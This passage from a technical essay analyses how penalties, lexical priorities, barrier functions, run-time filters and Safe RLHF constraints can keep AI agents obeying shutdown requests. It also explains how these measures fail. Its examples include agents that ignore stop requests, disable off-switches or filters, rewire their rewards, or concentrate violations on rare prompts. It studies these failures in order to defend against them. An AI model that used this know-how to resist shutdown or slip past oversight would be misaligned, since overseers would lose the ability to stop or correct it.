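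The benchmark results were mixed. C3PO finished over the limit on two tasks, both involving navigation. It removed about 92% of ordinary PPO's excess cost on one and half on the other. On two of the eight tasks, C3PO earned the most reward of the algorithms that stayed within the limit, out of eight tested. The gradual allowance may help agents find better policies. On a racing task, C3PO earned a reward of 25.9, while an older algorithm with the same kind of penalty and $w = 1$ earned 0.9, and both stayed within the limit.

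C3PO has no advantage over a plain penalty for a strict shutdown rule. Such a rule sets $d = 0$, so the remaining budget is $-C(\pi_k)$, which is never positive. The algorithm's penalty then becomes $\kappa$ times the predicted cost of the new policy.

### Control barrier functions

The barriers described so far limit an average over many runs. Control engineers use a related idea to keep a single system, such as a car or a robot, inside a safe region at every moment. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of barrier function in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. A reciprocal barrier function goes to infinity at the edge of the region, like the logarithmic barrier. A zeroing barrier function $h$ is positive inside the region and falls to zero at the edge.

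In its simplest form, $h$ is a control barrier function if in every state the system has an available action that ensures

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

for some fixed rate $k > 0$. If the system always takes such actions, $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-kt}$, so it never goes from positive to negative.

For the robot and its switch panel, let $h$ be the distance to the panel minus one metre, and let $k$ be 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 3 metres away, but only 0.1 metres per second when it is 1.2 metres away. C3PO limits the use of its cost budget in much the same way, but a control barrier function applies at every moment of every run.

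These functions need a margin too. Ames and colleagues assume that the safe region has an interior and that $h$ varies smoothly. Whether a switch works is a yes-or-no condition, which provides no such $h$, so the designer has to find a continuous quantity, such as distance, that gives warning before the switch stops working.

Designing a control barrier function by hand can be as hard as designing an optimal controller. Massiani and colleagues prove that training with a penalty can produce one. If the penalty is large enough that every doomed state has a lower value than every viable state, then the penalised value function minus a threshold between those two sets of values is a control barrier function for the viability kernel. The result holds in continuous time, for a closed and bounded kernel, if the value function is smooth on the kernel and has a nonzero slope at the kernel's edge.

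The threshold can be hard to find. When the reward for the simulated satellite penalised speed and thruster use, the only thresholds that worked lay between $-4.54$ and $-4.53$. A higher threshold selects a smaller region, and the satellite may not be able to stay inside it.

A safe value function is also tied to one particular task, whereas engineers can combine a control barrier function with any controller.

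### Blocking actions at run time

A barrier in the training objective affects only which policy training finds. Once the agent is deployed, the barrier no longer checks its actions. Control barrier functions usually work as filters on a running system. The task controller proposes an action $u_{\text{nom}}$, and the filter carries out the closest permitted one:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h.$$

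As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) explains, a system that starts in the safe region then stays there. If the robot's controller proposes approaching the panel at 1 metre per second from 1.2 metres away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.1 metres per second. It leaves a proposed speed of 0.05 metres per second unchanged.

This filter is the closest practical equivalent of a hard constraint. It removes the forbidden option regardless of its reward, and its guarantee doesn't depend on a penalty coefficient or on how the policy behaves in unfamiliar situations. A similar filter could reject a software agent's commands to alter its off-switch, but without a smooth $h$ it would have to recognise every harmful command.

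The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how actions change $h$, and on the agent being unable to tamper with the filter. An agent that could disable the filter could then disable the switch. The filter may also have no permitted action to choose, for example when a robot is moving too fast for its brakes. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive conditions that rule out this problem for some linear systems. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how filters can also leave a system stuck in the wrong place or moving in cycles, even if the original controller would have reached its target.

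Blocking also changes what the agent learns. If the filter is active during training, proposing a forbidden action has the same result as proposing its permitted substitute, so the agent has no incentive to stop proposing forbidden actions. If the filter later fails, the agent may carry them out. A penalty for each blocked proposal can fix this. At the exact optimum, any penalty above zero is enough, because the agent gains nothing from a blocked proposal that it couldn't get from a permitted one.

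## Absolute priority compared with large finite weights

A ban on violations, whether training or a filter enforces it, gives no way to choose between policies when all of them carry some risk. Lexical priority ranks policies by their expected violations and uses reward only to break ties, so even a tiny gain in safety outweighs any gain in reward. A finite penalty coefficient also ranks every policy, but it trades safety against reward at a fixed rate.

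### Two cases where the rules disagree

Suppose an agent receives stop requests by radio. At a nearby site, it has a 1.0% chance of missing a request and continuing to run, and the job there earns a reward of 2. At a distant site, the chance is 1.1% and the reward is 100. A hard constraint that allows no risk of a missed request rules out both sites. Lexical priority selects the nearby site because the risk is lower there. A penalty for missing a request selects the nearby site only if it exceeds 98,000, which is the extra reward of 98 divided by the extra risk of 0.001.

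In the second case, the agent can do a task that earns 10 and carries a one in a billion chance of a violation, or do nothing, which earns 0 and carries no risk. Under either a hard constraint or lexical priority, the agent does nothing. Under a penalty of one million, the risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.001, so the agent does the task. The penalty would have to exceed 10 billion to change its choice.

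| Rule | Risk of 1.0% or 1.1% | Risk of one in a billion or zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint, budget zero | No permitted option | Gives up the task |
| Lexical priority | Nearby site | Gives up the task |
| Penalty of one million | Nearby site | Does the task |

A designer can also give a constraint a fallback. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines one that ranks policies by safety alone if none reaches the required level. It would also select the nearby site. But it never uses reward to break a tie, so it would rank two equally risky sites equally, whereas lexical priority would select the one that earns more.

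When a violation-free option exists, lexical priority and a zero budget select the same policies. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates this with an agent whose goal is a short path to a target on the far side of some unsafe ground. Under both rules, the agent goes around. In the paper's illustration, an agent penalized for the distance it travels over unsafe ground goes across, but this depends on the penalty coefficient. If the unsafe ground is a circle, the way around is at most $\pi/2$ times as long as the straight stretch it replaces, so any coefficient above $\pi/2 - 1$, or about 0.57, keeps the agent out.

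Giving up a useful task to avoid a one in a billion risk seems excessive, and the same objection arises in ethics. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that under uncertainty, theories with lexical priorities are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. A shutdown rule could fail in all three ways. If it counts every risk, the agent will hardly ever work, because almost any action slightly changes the chance of a violation. If it counts only violations that are certain to happen, it will hardly ever apply. Some defenders of lexical priority would ignore very small risks, such as those below one in a million. But an agent could then take two million actions, each with a one in two million risk, without ever breaking the rule, even though its chance of at least one violation would be 63%.

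Learned estimates make this worse. Two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so a lexical agent would often choose based on estimation error and rarely compare rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm that allows each objective some slack, so that nearly equal estimates count as ties. However, the slack also lets the agent trade a little safety for reward.

### The Archimedean assumption

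Absolute priority and large finite weights differ on continuity, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of a single number exactly when they satisfy all four. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their ranking. Continuity corresponds to the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which is that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, exceed any other amount.

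Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes this as a break-even point. If A is the task that earns 10, B is doing nothing, and C is a violation with a penalty of one million, the break-even point is a violation probability of about one in 100,000.

Under lexical priority, there is no break-even point. Shakerinava and colleagues state the relevant assumption as an axiom called Safety First, under which a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. The gamble between A and C is therefore worse than B unless the probability of a violation is zero, in which case it is better.

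Preferences without continuity can still be coherent. Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms lead to expected utilities that are lists of numbers, which the agent compares in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues show that with one unsafe outcome the list needs only two numbers. The agent compares the probability of safety first and the expected reward from safe outcomes second. They also prove that in finite discounted problems some deterministic policy is lexically best from every starting state. With a positive risk budget, the best policy may depend on the starting state.

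### An argument that shutdown needs infinite priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a shutdown instruction must have lexical priority over every task. In their model, a human tells the agent either to shut down or to stay on. The agent then chooses whether to shut down and which task action to take. They set three requirements:

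1. The agent never blocks shutdown when told to shut down.
2. It never causes shutdown when told to stay on.
3. Its preferences about tasks don't depend on whether it shuts down, and the reverse.

The third requirement makes utility a sum of two parts, one for the shutdown choice and one for the task. Let $d$ be the largest difference in task value between any two actions. If the shutdown part did not depend on the instruction, "off" would have to be worth at least $d$ more than "on" to meet the first requirement, and at least $d$ less to meet the second. Both can't hold, so the shutdown part must depend on the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues add a bonus $\beta$ for following the instruction, and any $\beta$ above $d$ satisfies all three requirements.

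So far a finite bonus is enough, and the paper proves that it makes the agent rank its options exactly as a lexical agent would. But if disobeying lets the agent complete $k$ tasks, it could gain up to $kd$, so $\beta$ must exceed $kd$. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, no finite $\beta$ is enough for every $k$. An infinite bonus would fix this but make the agent useless, because every obedient option would have infinite utility and the agent could no longer tell a good task action from a bad one. A two-level lexical utility avoids both problems.

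The argument depends on the premise that the task value at stake in one shutdown decision has no upper limit, while the agent receives the bonus only once. For any fixed number of tasks, a large enough finite bonus works. With $d = 10$ and three tasks, the number in the paper's illustration, any bonus above 30 is enough. A designer can also limit the total by discounting. If the agent does one task per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted gain can never exceed 10/0.01 = 1,000, however long the run. Alternatively, the agent could lose the bonus again for each task it does in defiance of the instruction. Any bonus above 10 would then be enough for every $k$, provided the tripwire kept registering the disobedience.

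Benavoli and colleagues recognise that small risks are a problem for strict rules. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a strict rule against killing might stop a robot from driving to fetch a coffee. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and designers can model its consequences. This argument works well for obedience, since an agent that has received a request either stops or doesn't. It is weaker for non-interference, because many ordinary actions slightly change the chance that a request arrives.

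They also warn that an agent may not learn the right utility from human choices. If the data don't record which instruction the human gave, the agent learns to favour whichever of "on" and "off" people chose more often. They recommend building in the shutdown part of the utility and learning only the task values, but leave implementing a lexical utility to future work.

### When a finite weight gives the lexical choice

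Bounded task reward is necessary for a finite weight to do the work of lexical priority in general, but it is not sufficient. Differences in risk must also have a minimum size. Suppose that no two options differ in task reward by more than $D$, and that any two options with different expected violations differ by at least $\delta$. Then every penalty coefficient

$$p > \frac{D}{\delta}$$

ranks the options exactly as lexical priority does. The safer of two options gains at least $p\delta$ from lower penalties and loses at most $D$ in reward, so it comes out ahead. If two options are equally safe, reward decides. In the one in a billion example, $D = 10$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, which gives the threshold of 10 billion.

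A finite discounted problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference $\delta$ between their expected violations. A large enough penalty coefficient therefore gives the same best policies as lexical priority. This extends the exact-penalty threshold to problems where every policy risks a violation.

No coefficient reproduces the lexical ranking of *all* policies, however, because randomized policies can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no ordinary scalar reward ranks all policies lexically unless safety or task reward is trivial, or the two are equivalent or exact opposites. They also show that a scalar reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal, as long as its action depends only on the current state. The two results are compatible because the second concerns only which policy ranks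 first.

The ranking below the best policy matters because training seldom finds that policy. Suppose training produces two policies, and the second has a violation probability one in a million higher but earns 10 more reward. With a penalty of one million, the extra risk lowers the second policy's expected score by only 1, so it still scores higher than the first, but the first ranks higher under lexical priority.

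The weights can also be impractically large when there are many objectives. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) describes matching problems with $n$ objectives in which one efficient outcome is optimal only if the first weight is at least $(n-1)^{n-1}$ times the last. For ten objectives, that is a factor of about 387 million. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that earlier methods for turning lexicographic linear programs into weighted sums use weights that depend on the limits in the constraints. A designer who changes those limits may need new weights.

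### Nayebi's five weights

Nayebi uses finite weights. In the single-round version of the problem, an agent sends a message and then either disables the switch and acts, waits for human approval, or shuts itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five components, $\alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$, with the weights in decreasing order.

| Component | What it measures | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
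| $U_1$, deference | 1 for waiting, $-1$ for acting or shutting off unasked | 35 |
| $U_2$, switch access | Minus the change in the predicted probability that the switch works | 30 |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise $-1$ | 22 |
| $U_4$, caution | Minus the average change in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals | 21 |
| $U_5$, task | Task utility, between $-B$ and $B$ | 1 |

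Nayebi proves that the best policy waits, tells the truth, has no avoidable impact and otherwise pursues the task, if three conditions hold:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{W1:}\quad & \alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\\
\text{W2:}\quad & \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\\
\text{W3:}\quad & \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5
\end{aligned}$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the value of $U_4$ for the smallest impact that counts. Each condition compares a forbidden choice with its replacement. Waiting instead of acting raises deference by 2 and, at worst, lowers truthfulness by 2, caution by 1 and task utility by $2B$. Waiting is therefore better if $2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$, which is W1. Replacing a lie with the truth gives W2 in the same way, and replacing a high-impact message with a harmless one gives W3. In W3, $2B$ corresponds to $D$ and $|c_{\min}|$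 to $\delta$.

With $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -0.1$, the example weights meet all three conditions: 35 exceeds 33.5, 22 exceeds 11.5, and 21 exceeds 20. The last margin is thin, and if the agent had two tasks at stake instead of one, $B$ would be 2 and W3 would require a caution weight above 40. Benavoli and colleagues use infinite weights because of this dependence on $k$, while Nayebi avoids the dependence by assuming a fixed bound on task utility.

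Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the weights allow trade-offs between components. Lowering the probability that the switch works by one percentage point reduces the combined utility by $30 \times 0.01 = 0.3$, while task utility can rise by up to 2. The theorem holds without ruling out this trade because waiting never affects the switch in this game, which is also why $\alpha_2$ appears in none of the three conditions. These weights would not be enough in a game where the agent could weaken the switch slightly while it waited.

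### Learning errors and longer runs

A trained agent has only estimates of the five components, and it may not find the best policy for them. Nayebi bounds the resulting failure rate with three margins, which are the smallest losses from acting without approval, from lying and from causing avoidable impact:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_1 &= 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 3\\
\Delta_2 &= 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 21\\
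\Delta_3 &= |c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 0.1
\end{aligned}$$

An agent that acts without approval with probability $P$ loses at least $3P$ compared with one that waits. If its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, $P$ can be at most $\varepsilon/3$. Adding the same bounds for lying and impact gives

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac13 + \frac1{21} + \frac1{0.1}\right)\varepsilon \approx 10.4\,\varepsilon.$$

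The combined error is $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the policy falls short of the best one and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the learned utility. A failure rate below 1% requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.001. Nearly all of the 10.4 comes from the small third margin.

If each component could be wrong by up to $\eta$, the weighted sum could be wrong by $109\eta$, because the weights add up to 109. Even with perfect planning, meeting this standard would require an $\eta$ of at most about two parts in a million. The factor of 4 is conservative, since a planner that is within $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ of the best score on the *learned* utility loses at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ on the true one, but replacing the 4 with a 2 only doubles the allowed error.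 Nayebi's abstract also describes the errors as mean-squared, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. A network with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in the rare situation where someone asks it to stop.

When an agent acts over several rounds, a violation now might also improve every later round. Nayebi's theorem for this case therefore requires each margin to exceed $2 \times 109 \times \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If the smallest margin is 0.1, $\gamma$ must be below about 0.0005, so the agent would give almost no weight to later rounds.

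Choosing other weights helps only slightly. W1 and the ordering of the weights require the first four to add up to more than $4.5\alpha_4$, while the third margin is always below $0.1\alpha_4$. The condition therefore fails for every $\gamma$ above about 0.011. Nayebi gives a limit of about 0.048 but overlooks that the three larger weights must grow along with $\alpha_4$. The error bound also grows quickly, by a factor of 10,101 over three rounds at $\gamma = 0.01$.

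For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. If clipping keeps each round's total between $-K$ and $K$, a violation can lower that round's total by at most $2K$. The theorem requires a margin above $2K\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $2K$ once $\gamma$ reaches 0.5, so no penalty can meet it if every round is clipped this way. These limits come from the theorem's worst-case treatment of later rounds, not from finite weights.

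### The impossibility result for a single reward

Nayebi presents the five components as a way around an impossibility result, which says that no single scalar reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria. Yet the weighted components add up to one number in each round, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of those numbers, so their weighted sum is itself a scalar reward. The two results can both hold only because they rest on different assumptions about what the agent can do.

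The impossibility result assumes an environment where shutting down earns 0 forever, some states that humans consider catastrophic earn positive reward, and an action called REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice any genuine reward. An agent that expects positive reward from continuing will refuse to shut down, and it will rewire its rewards if it can.

The single-round game has no REWIRE action. If the multi-round game had one, the weighted sum would also fail. With the example weights, the best possible round scores 58, so an agent that rewired would score more than 116 per round afterward. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never rewired could collect at most 580. An agent that rewired in the first round would collect more than 935, even if that round scored the worst possible $-109$. A lexical agent would also rewire if the action raised the first number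 in its list.

An agent gains nothing by overwriting the numbers it will receive later if it judges outcomes by its present utility function instead of by those numbers. This holds whether it receives one number or five. Keeping the components separate still helps in practice, because developers can test each one before they choose the weights.

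## Policies that never give a violation zero probability

The exact-penalty results compare policies that violate the constraint with the best policy that never does. A language model sampled in the usual way gives every possible action some probability, so training can't produce a policy that strictly satisfies a shutdown rule. Training can still make violations very rare, and in theory a modest penalty is enough to do this.

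### Softmax policies

Most policy networks with a finite list of actions compute a score $z_a$ for each action $a$ and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. Suppose the only actions are complying with a stop request and ignoring it, and complying scores $g$ higher. The agent then ignores the request with probability $1/(1 + e^g)$, which is about one in a million when $g$ is 13.8 and one in a billion when $g$ is 20.7.

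A language model chooses each token, a short chunk of text, using the softmax function, which gives every possible token a positive probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. The software that prepares training text splits each string into tokens in one standard way, so the many other possible splits never appear in the training data, however large it is. Models still give each of these splits some probability, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

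No softmax policy satisfies $N(\pi) = 0$, so the strict constrained problem has no solution among these policies. The plain penalised problem has none either. For example, if a violation gains 10 and the penalty $p$ is above 10, the expected score $q(10 - p)$ rises toward 0 as the violation probability $q$ falls, but no softmax policy reaches 0.

Exact zeros require another mechanism. Vieira and colleagues obtain them by rejecting non-standard outputs when the model generates text, or by building the restriction into the architecture. A developer can also make the model always choose its most likely token. In the two-action case, the model then always takes the likelier action, whether that is complying with the request or ignoring it.

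### The best policy near a reference model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually start from an existing model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. Without this term, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

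$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses $y$. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Let $r(y)$ be the reward for a response, and let $v(y)$ be 1 if the response is a violation and 0 if it isn't. The training objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\bigl[r(y) - p\,v(y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

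where $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - p\,v(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms of this formula, solve for $r(y) - p\,v(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective. The reference policy cancels out, which leaves

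$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole run. If the environment adds randomness, the agent can't change the environment's probabilities, so the formula instead applies to one action at a time, with $r(y)$ replaced by a value that includes later rewards.

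In either case, the penalty multiplies the weight of a violation by $e^{-p/\beta}$, which is positive for every finite $p$, so no finite penalty rules out a violation that the reference policy can commit. An infinite penalty makes this factor 0 for violations and 1 for everything else. Korbak and colleagues use such a filter to define a dialogue system that never curses, although their printed formula swaps the two values. They warn that a trained model may be unable to represent this kind of target, and a softmax network cannot represent it.

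The KL term breaks calmness, the condition that small violations bring only proportionally small gains. Raising the violation probability from zero to a small $q$ brings the policy closer to the reference, which improves the objective by roughly $\beta q \log(1/q)$. The gain per unit of violation grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, but only logarithmically, so a moderate penalty is enough to keep the violation rate low.

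### How much a low violation rate costs

Suppose again that the agent gains 10 by ignoring a stop request. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the reference policy ignores 5% of requests. The formula gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\,e^{10-p}.$$

For a violation rate of one in a million, $p$ must be about 20.9. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate raises the required $p$ by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

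| Penalty $p$ | Probability of ignoring the request |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 15 | 0.035% |
| 20.9 | 1 in a million |
| 23.2 | 1 in 10 million |
| 30 | 1 in 9 billion |

The violation rate now changes gradually around a penalty of 10 instead of abruptly. A penalty of exactly 10 cancels the gain and leaves the violation rate equal to the reference policy's. Under the general bound for approximate compliance, $10/p$, it would take a penalty of 10 million to guarantee a rate of one in a million. That bound applies much more broadly, whereas the formula describes the exact optimum of one known objective.

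The reference rate makes little difference to the required penalty. Even if the reference policy ignored 95% of requests, a penalty of 26.8 would bring the rate down to one in a million. $\beta$ matters more, because the part of the penalty above 10 is proportional to it. With the original 5% rate, the required penalty is 11.1 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 119 for $\beta = 10$.

A low violation rate requires a larger penalty when an action only risks a violation than when it always causes one. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra unit of reward and has a one in a thousand chance of disabling the off-switch. If the reference policy takes it 5% of the time and $\beta = 1$, a violation rate of one in a million requires a penalty of about 4,960, and each further tenfold reduction in the rate adds about 2,300 to the penalty.

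A penalty that suppresses common violations can also fail to suppress a rare, high-reward one. Suppose the reference policy commits some other violation only once in a million opportunities, but gains 30 when it does. With a penalty of 20.9, training raises the rate of this violation to about 0.9%. A developer who sampled the reference policy a few thousand times would probably not have seen the violation.

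In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) train for reward and safety in separate steps, which is possible because exponentials multiply. In the stop-request example, training for reward alone raises the violation rate from 5% to 99.9%, and a second step with a penalty of 20.9 lowers it to one in a million. At the exact optimum, the order of the two steps makes no difference.

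### Rare violations in a large deployment

An agent that ignores one in a million stop requests will ignore about a thousand if it receives a billion. Testing may not reveal such a low rate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that a test of $n$ samples is uninformative about rates far below $1/n$, because it will almost always find no cases. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, operators would need about three million tests without a violation.

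Developers can learn more from a test by measuring each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a small test to the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the larger set comes from the same distribution as the test prompts.

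Users who want a violation can also search for prompts that make it more likely. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, within their theoretical framework, such prompts exist for any behaviour a model can exhibit at all.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements. In the standard version, raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

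*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a safety constraint. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model $C$, whose output is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

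Dai and colleagues first state the constraint for every case: $C(y,x) \le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every response $y$ that the model might give. A softmax model can't satisfy this if any harmful response exists, because it might give any response. They considered the requirement hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[C(y,x)\bigr] + d \le 0,$$

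where $d$ is a number the developer sets to control how often harmful responses occur. A Lagrange multiplier that adjusts during training enforces the limit.

Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small open model, both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that address this, one that gives a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average.

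### Why a safe average can hide unsafe responses

A limit on average cost lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response is unsafe. The problem is worse for rare prompts. If 999 responses out of 1,000 have a cost of −10, the remaining one can have a cost of up to 9,990 and the model still meets the limit.

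If a constraint counts each violation as 1 and everything else as 0, nothing can offset a violation, but a limit above zero still allows violations to concentrate on a few prompts. For example, if the limit is one violation per 1,000 prompts and one prompt in 2,000 is a stop request, an agent could ignore every stop request and stay within the limit.

Optimisation encourages this concentration because the penalty is the same on every prompt, while the gain from a violation varies. With $\beta = 1$, a 5% reference rate and a penalty of 20.9, the agent ignores one request in a million when the gain is 10 and about three quarters of requests when the gain is 25. If only one request in a million offers the larger gain, the overall rate is still below two in a million. Jones and colleagues also find that much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few prompts most likely to produce the behaviour.

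Peng and colleagues' remedy is to rectify the cost of each response before averaging, so the penalty is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, C(y,x))\bigr].$$

The amount of violation is zero only if the model never gives a harmful response. The penalty coefficient rises while violations continue and never falls. Violations never stop completely in a softmax model, so the coefficient would keep rising if Peng and colleagues did not cap it.

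In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not improve safety further, while the rectified version reduced the number of unsafe responses. They also compared their method with Safe RLHF and stepwise alignment on two small models. The table gives the percentage of responses judged safe.

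| Training method | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B, cost model | Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 44.0 | 23.7 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| Stepwise alignment | 80.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| Rectified per response | 96.1 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

The two judges scored responses to different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the difference between their results. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's lower figures are more informative. Rectifying each response gave better results under both judges, but neither model came close to zero violations.

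### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed rectified penalty. If $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ the average cost, they maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\, J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

where $d$ is now the cost limit. Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. It states that if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy $\hat\pi$ exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best compliant policy $\pi^*$.

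The claim about reward is correct, but the constant is too small by a factor of two. Let $e$ be the amount by which $\hat\pi$ exceeds the limit. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, which pays no penalty,

$$\lambda e \le J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi^*) \le 2R_{\max}.$$

An excess of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $\lambda \ge 2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The published proof assumes that the compliant policy's average reward is at least zero, which doesn't follow from the bound on rewards.

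A small counterexample shows that this matters. Suppose complying earns a reward of −1 at no cost, violating earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, and the cost limit is zero. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the theorem permits $\lambda = 1.67$. A policy that always violates then scores $1 - 1.67 = -0.67$. This is higher than the −1 for complying, even though the policy exceeds the limit by 1. The original constant is correct if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$.

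The theorem also omits the KL term that Pandit and colleagues use in training. With that term, and with $\pi^*$ as the best compliant policy for the regularised objective, the same argument gives

$$\lambda \ge \frac{2R_{\max} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\varepsilon}.$$

The convex exact-penalty theorem can give a stronger guarantee when the limit is positive. If some policy, such as refusing every request, has an average cost $s$ below the limit, then without the KL term any $\lambda$ above $2R_{\max}/s$ leaves no excess over the limit.

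All of these guarantees apply to the average cost. Pandit and colleagues' cost model gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and their tests of $\lambda$ treat scores below 0.5 as safe. If the limit on the average is also 0.5, and safe responses score 0.05 and unsafe ones 0.95, half of all responses can be unsafe. They argue that enforcing safety for each response would require a worst-case constraint, which makes training brittle. But Peng and colleagues penalize each response separately and then take an ordinary average, which doesn't require a worst-case constraint.

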